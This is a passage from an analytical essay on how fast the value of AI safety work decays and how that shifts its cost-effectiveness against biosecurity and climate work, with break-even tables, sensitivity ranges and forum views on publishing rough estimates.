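| Climate | 4, 10, 26 years | 0.54, 0.74, 0.88 | 0.22, 0.42, 0.65 |

Dividing the AI safety share by another field's share shows how decay changes the comparison. A ratio of 0.5 means that decay halves AI safety's cost-effectiveness relative to that field.

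| Comparison | Mean wait | AI low, other high | Both middle | AI high, other low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety ÷ biosecurity | 5 years | 0.26 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| AI safety ÷ biosecurity | 20 years | 0.11 | 0.49 | 3.3 |
| AI safety ÷ climate | 5 years | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| AI safety ÷ climate | 20 years | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.9 |

With the middle values, the relative cost-effectiveness of AI safety falls by between a third and three-fifths. Someone who thought it was ten times as cost-effective as climate work would now put the figure at four to six times, and someone who started at 1.5 times would now prefer climate work. Only the most unfavourable combination, with a mean wait of 20 years, removes almost all of a tenfold lead.

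Giving every field the same wait is a strong assumption that understates AI safety's relative value. Biosecurity work with an eight-year half-life keeps 19% of its value over the 50-year mean wait for a severe pandemic assumed earlier, compared with 46% for AI safety work with a three-year half-life and a five-year wait. AI safety's relative position then improves by a factor of 2.5, although its work expires much faster. If AI soon makes it easier to engineer a pathogen, the two waits will be closer and this advantage will shrink.

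Replacement has the opposite effect. If AI safety work has a replacement rate of 0.5 a year, its middle ratio to biosecurity at the five-year wait falls from 0.66 to 0.31. The comparison is fair only if the analyst also considers who else would have bought the ventilation equipment.

### How fast would decay have to be?

Since the half-lives are guesses, it helps to calculate how short they would have to be to change a decision. This kind of break-even analysis is common when nobody can measure a benefit. In October 2025, the research organisation RAND published a report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. The discussion site Society Speaks (2026) describes a study of the same question for a major national investment in trustworthy AI research.

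Suppose AI safety starts L times as cost-effective as a field whose work doesn't decay. The lead disappears when L times the decay factor equals 1. If the date is uncertain, with a mean wait of T years, this happens at

δ = (L − 1) ÷ T

and if the date is known to be T years away, it happens at

δ = ln(L) ÷ T

For a tenfold lead and an uncertain date, the break-even rate is 1.8 a year if the mean wait is five years and 0.45 if it is 20. For a known date, the rate is 0.46 a year if the wait is five years and 0.12 if it is 20. The table converts these rates to half-lives and adds two other leads.

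| Initial lead of AI safety | Uncertain date, mean wait 5 years | Uncertain date, mean wait 20 years | Known date, 5 years away | Known date, 20 years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.5 years | 14 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 10 times | 4.6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 6 years |
| 100 times | 13 days | 7 weeks | 9 months | 3 years |

If the date is uncertain and the mean wait is five years, very little AI safety work decays fast enough to lose a tenfold lead per dollar. A correction trained into a single model might lose it, since its half-life is perhaps three to eight months. If the mean wait is 20 years, most recipes against specific faults would lose it too. A twofold lead could be lost in every column, because many interpretability methods have half-lives under three years.

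The uncertain-date columns allow for a very early catastrophe. If no catastrophe can happen in the next three years but the mean wait is still 20 years, the break-even half-life for a tenfold lead doubles from 18 months to three years.

These figures are also too strict if work in the other field loses value over time. If climate work has a ten-year half-life, a tenfold lead for AI safety work disappears only when the half-life of AI safety work drops to 3.3 months with a five-year mean wait, or 7.3 months with a 20-year mean wait.

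### Why climate damage needs a different unit

The ratios above compare how well work keeps its value but don't measure its initial value, which for climate work is hard to express in basis points. Most of the expected harm from warming consists of heat, floods, lost crops and early deaths, which could be terrible without threatening human survival. Jones suggests that the spending model could also be applied to climate change, but the model covers only a one-time risk of extinction and would miss nearly all of this harm.

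An analyst can convert extinction risk into money or climate damage into extinction risk. To show how much depends on the choice, suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI safety project removes one basis point of extinction risk for $1 billion and a climate project avoids a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the same amount. If each tonne causes $100 of damage, the climate project is worth $100 billion.

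The basis point equals 800,000 expected deaths. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, which makes the AI project worth $8 trillion, 80 times as much as the climate project. But the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, as a commenter points out on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper. At $5,000 per life, the AI project is worth $4 billion, a twenty-fifth as much as the climate project.

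Both prices are legitimate, but it is a mistake to mix them in one comparison. The $10 million is what people in a rich country will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and the $5,000 is what it costs a donor to save someone else's life by another route. Estimates of damage per tonne usually include deaths, often at values much closer to $10 million than to $5,000, so an analyst who values lives at $5,000 in the AI project has to recalculate the climate damage at that value too. Some of the apparent reversal would then disappear.

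Converting in the other direction, from warming to extinction risk, gives yet another answer. If each degree of warming added one basis point to the risk of extinction (another invented figure), the 0.00045°C that the climate project avoids would reduce that risk by 0.00045 basis points, and the AI project would be about 2,200 times as good. That comparison leaves out any deaths and poverty that warming causes short of extinction.

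A comparison in dollars also involves an unstated choice about whose lives to count. Extinction prevents all future generations from existing, whereas ordinary warming mostly makes their lives worse. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that governments should set catastrophe policy by standard cost-benefit analysis, and that this alone would justify much more spending. They object to relying on the value of the far future because the argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. For a government, that is a good reason to count present lives and use official values in both fields. A donor who cares equally about future people would need another unit, and counting those people would raise the value of preventing extinction much more than the value of limiting warming.

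### How much of the disagreement comes from decay

The table compares the effect of changing the half-life with the effect of changing other inputs. Each row changes one input and holds the others constant.

| Input | Range | Highest result ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life of AI safety work, uncertain date, mean wait 5 years | 1 to 10 years | 3 |
| The same, mean wait 20 years | 1 to 10 years | 6 |
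| The same, date known to be 5 years away | 1 to 10 years | 23 |
| Chance that a project has any effect (Duffy) | 20% to 90% | 4.5 |
| Chance that an effect is good (Duffy) | 55% to 90% | About 2 |
| Size of the risk | 1% to 10% | 10 |
| Risk removed by the AI safety community so far (NunoSempere) | 0.01% to 2% | 200 |
| Growth in the value of the future (Muñoz Morán) | None to cubic | About 6 million |

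When the date of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, depreciation matters about as much as the chance of success and less than the size of the risk. It would matter much more if the date were known, but nobody can know it exactly.

A larger risk doesn't always raise the value of a project in proportion. In Gan's model of compute allocation, shifting computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Tripling the initial risk therefore only about doubles the benefit, from 11 percentage points to 24. (Gan measures the cost in services that customers lose, so these results don't convert to dollars.)

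The value of the future outweighs everything else in the table. When users of the cross-cause model allow for a long future, the result depends mostly on how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space. A project might also backfire. With 150,000 random samples, the estimated value of reducing existential risk switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilizes only with billions of samples. Rethink Priorities therefore considers the model inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes. But the value of the future largely cancels when a funder compares AI safety with biosecurity, provided that both prevent similar catastrophes, so decay matters relatively more in that comparison than in one with climate.

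The cross-cause model also draws each input independently, although the inputs are connected. For decay, the most important connection is to the pace of AI progress. Suppose fast progress means a half-life of one year and a mean wait of two years, while slow progress means a half-life of five years and a mean wait of ten. The share left is 0.42 in both cases, because faster progress shortens the half-life and the wait by the same factor. Pairing the one-year half-life with a 20-year wait gives 0.07, but this describes a world in which AI changes very fast and still takes two decades to become dangerous. This could happen if, for instance, new methods kept replacing old ones without making AI much more capable, but it deserves less weight than the other two cases.

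### Are such estimates worth making?

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked in a forum thread, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities as GiveWell does for global health. Michael Dickens answered that nobody could do so nearly as rigorously. He said an estimator would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens still thought people underrate rough estimates and should put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

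Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and used to work at GiveWell, added that estimates for AI safety are less useful than those for global health because beliefs about what works in AI safety change quickly, so the estimates go out of date. Interpretability research can come into fashion and go out again within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on a study that took eight years from start to publication.

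NunoSempere's thresholds illustrate Zabel's point. They appeared on the forum in July 2026, years after NunoSempere wrote them, and assume that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk. Dividing this money by the total risk gives a threshold of $5.4 million per basis point, and projects that reduce risk for less than that deserve enthusiastic funding. If the available money tripled, so would the threshold. The method would still work, but anyone using the old figure would turn down projects that funders could now afford.

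This is a stronger argument for making quick estimates and revising them often than for making none. Funders have to choose between projects anyway, and a grantmaker's unstated impression is still an estimate, but one that nobody else can check or update. Zabel also thinks that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to published figures, which limits how much effort the figures deserve. But large donors already use such figures in private. In the same thread, a Longview Philanthropy staff member said that the organization, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates.

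Neel Nanda suggested making estimates conditional on a worldview, for example by estimating the effect of an extra million dollars if a given set of assumptions about AI is true. The table of ranges above supports this. The most extreme views about the size of the risk and the value of the future mostly determine an average over all views. An estimate for one view can show whether the half-life changes the decision.

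In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that governments require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the US government has done for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such prices would help funders estimate the size of the potential loss, but not how much a dollar of safety work reduces the chance of that loss, which accounts for most of the guesswork in this section.

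Publishing a rough number also lets other people correct it. Dickens compared a benchmark that tests how AI models treat animals with conventional animal advocacy, using inputs he described as extremely made-up. Artūrs Kaņepājs replied in the thread that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, a tenth of what Dickens assumed. That correction changed the benchmark's estimated cost-effectiveness by more than the whole range of half-lives does for AI safety work when the date is uncertain. If an estimate gives its half-life and expected wait separately, a reader with a newer forecast can correct its treatment of decay in the same way, by changing those two numbers and keeping the rest.
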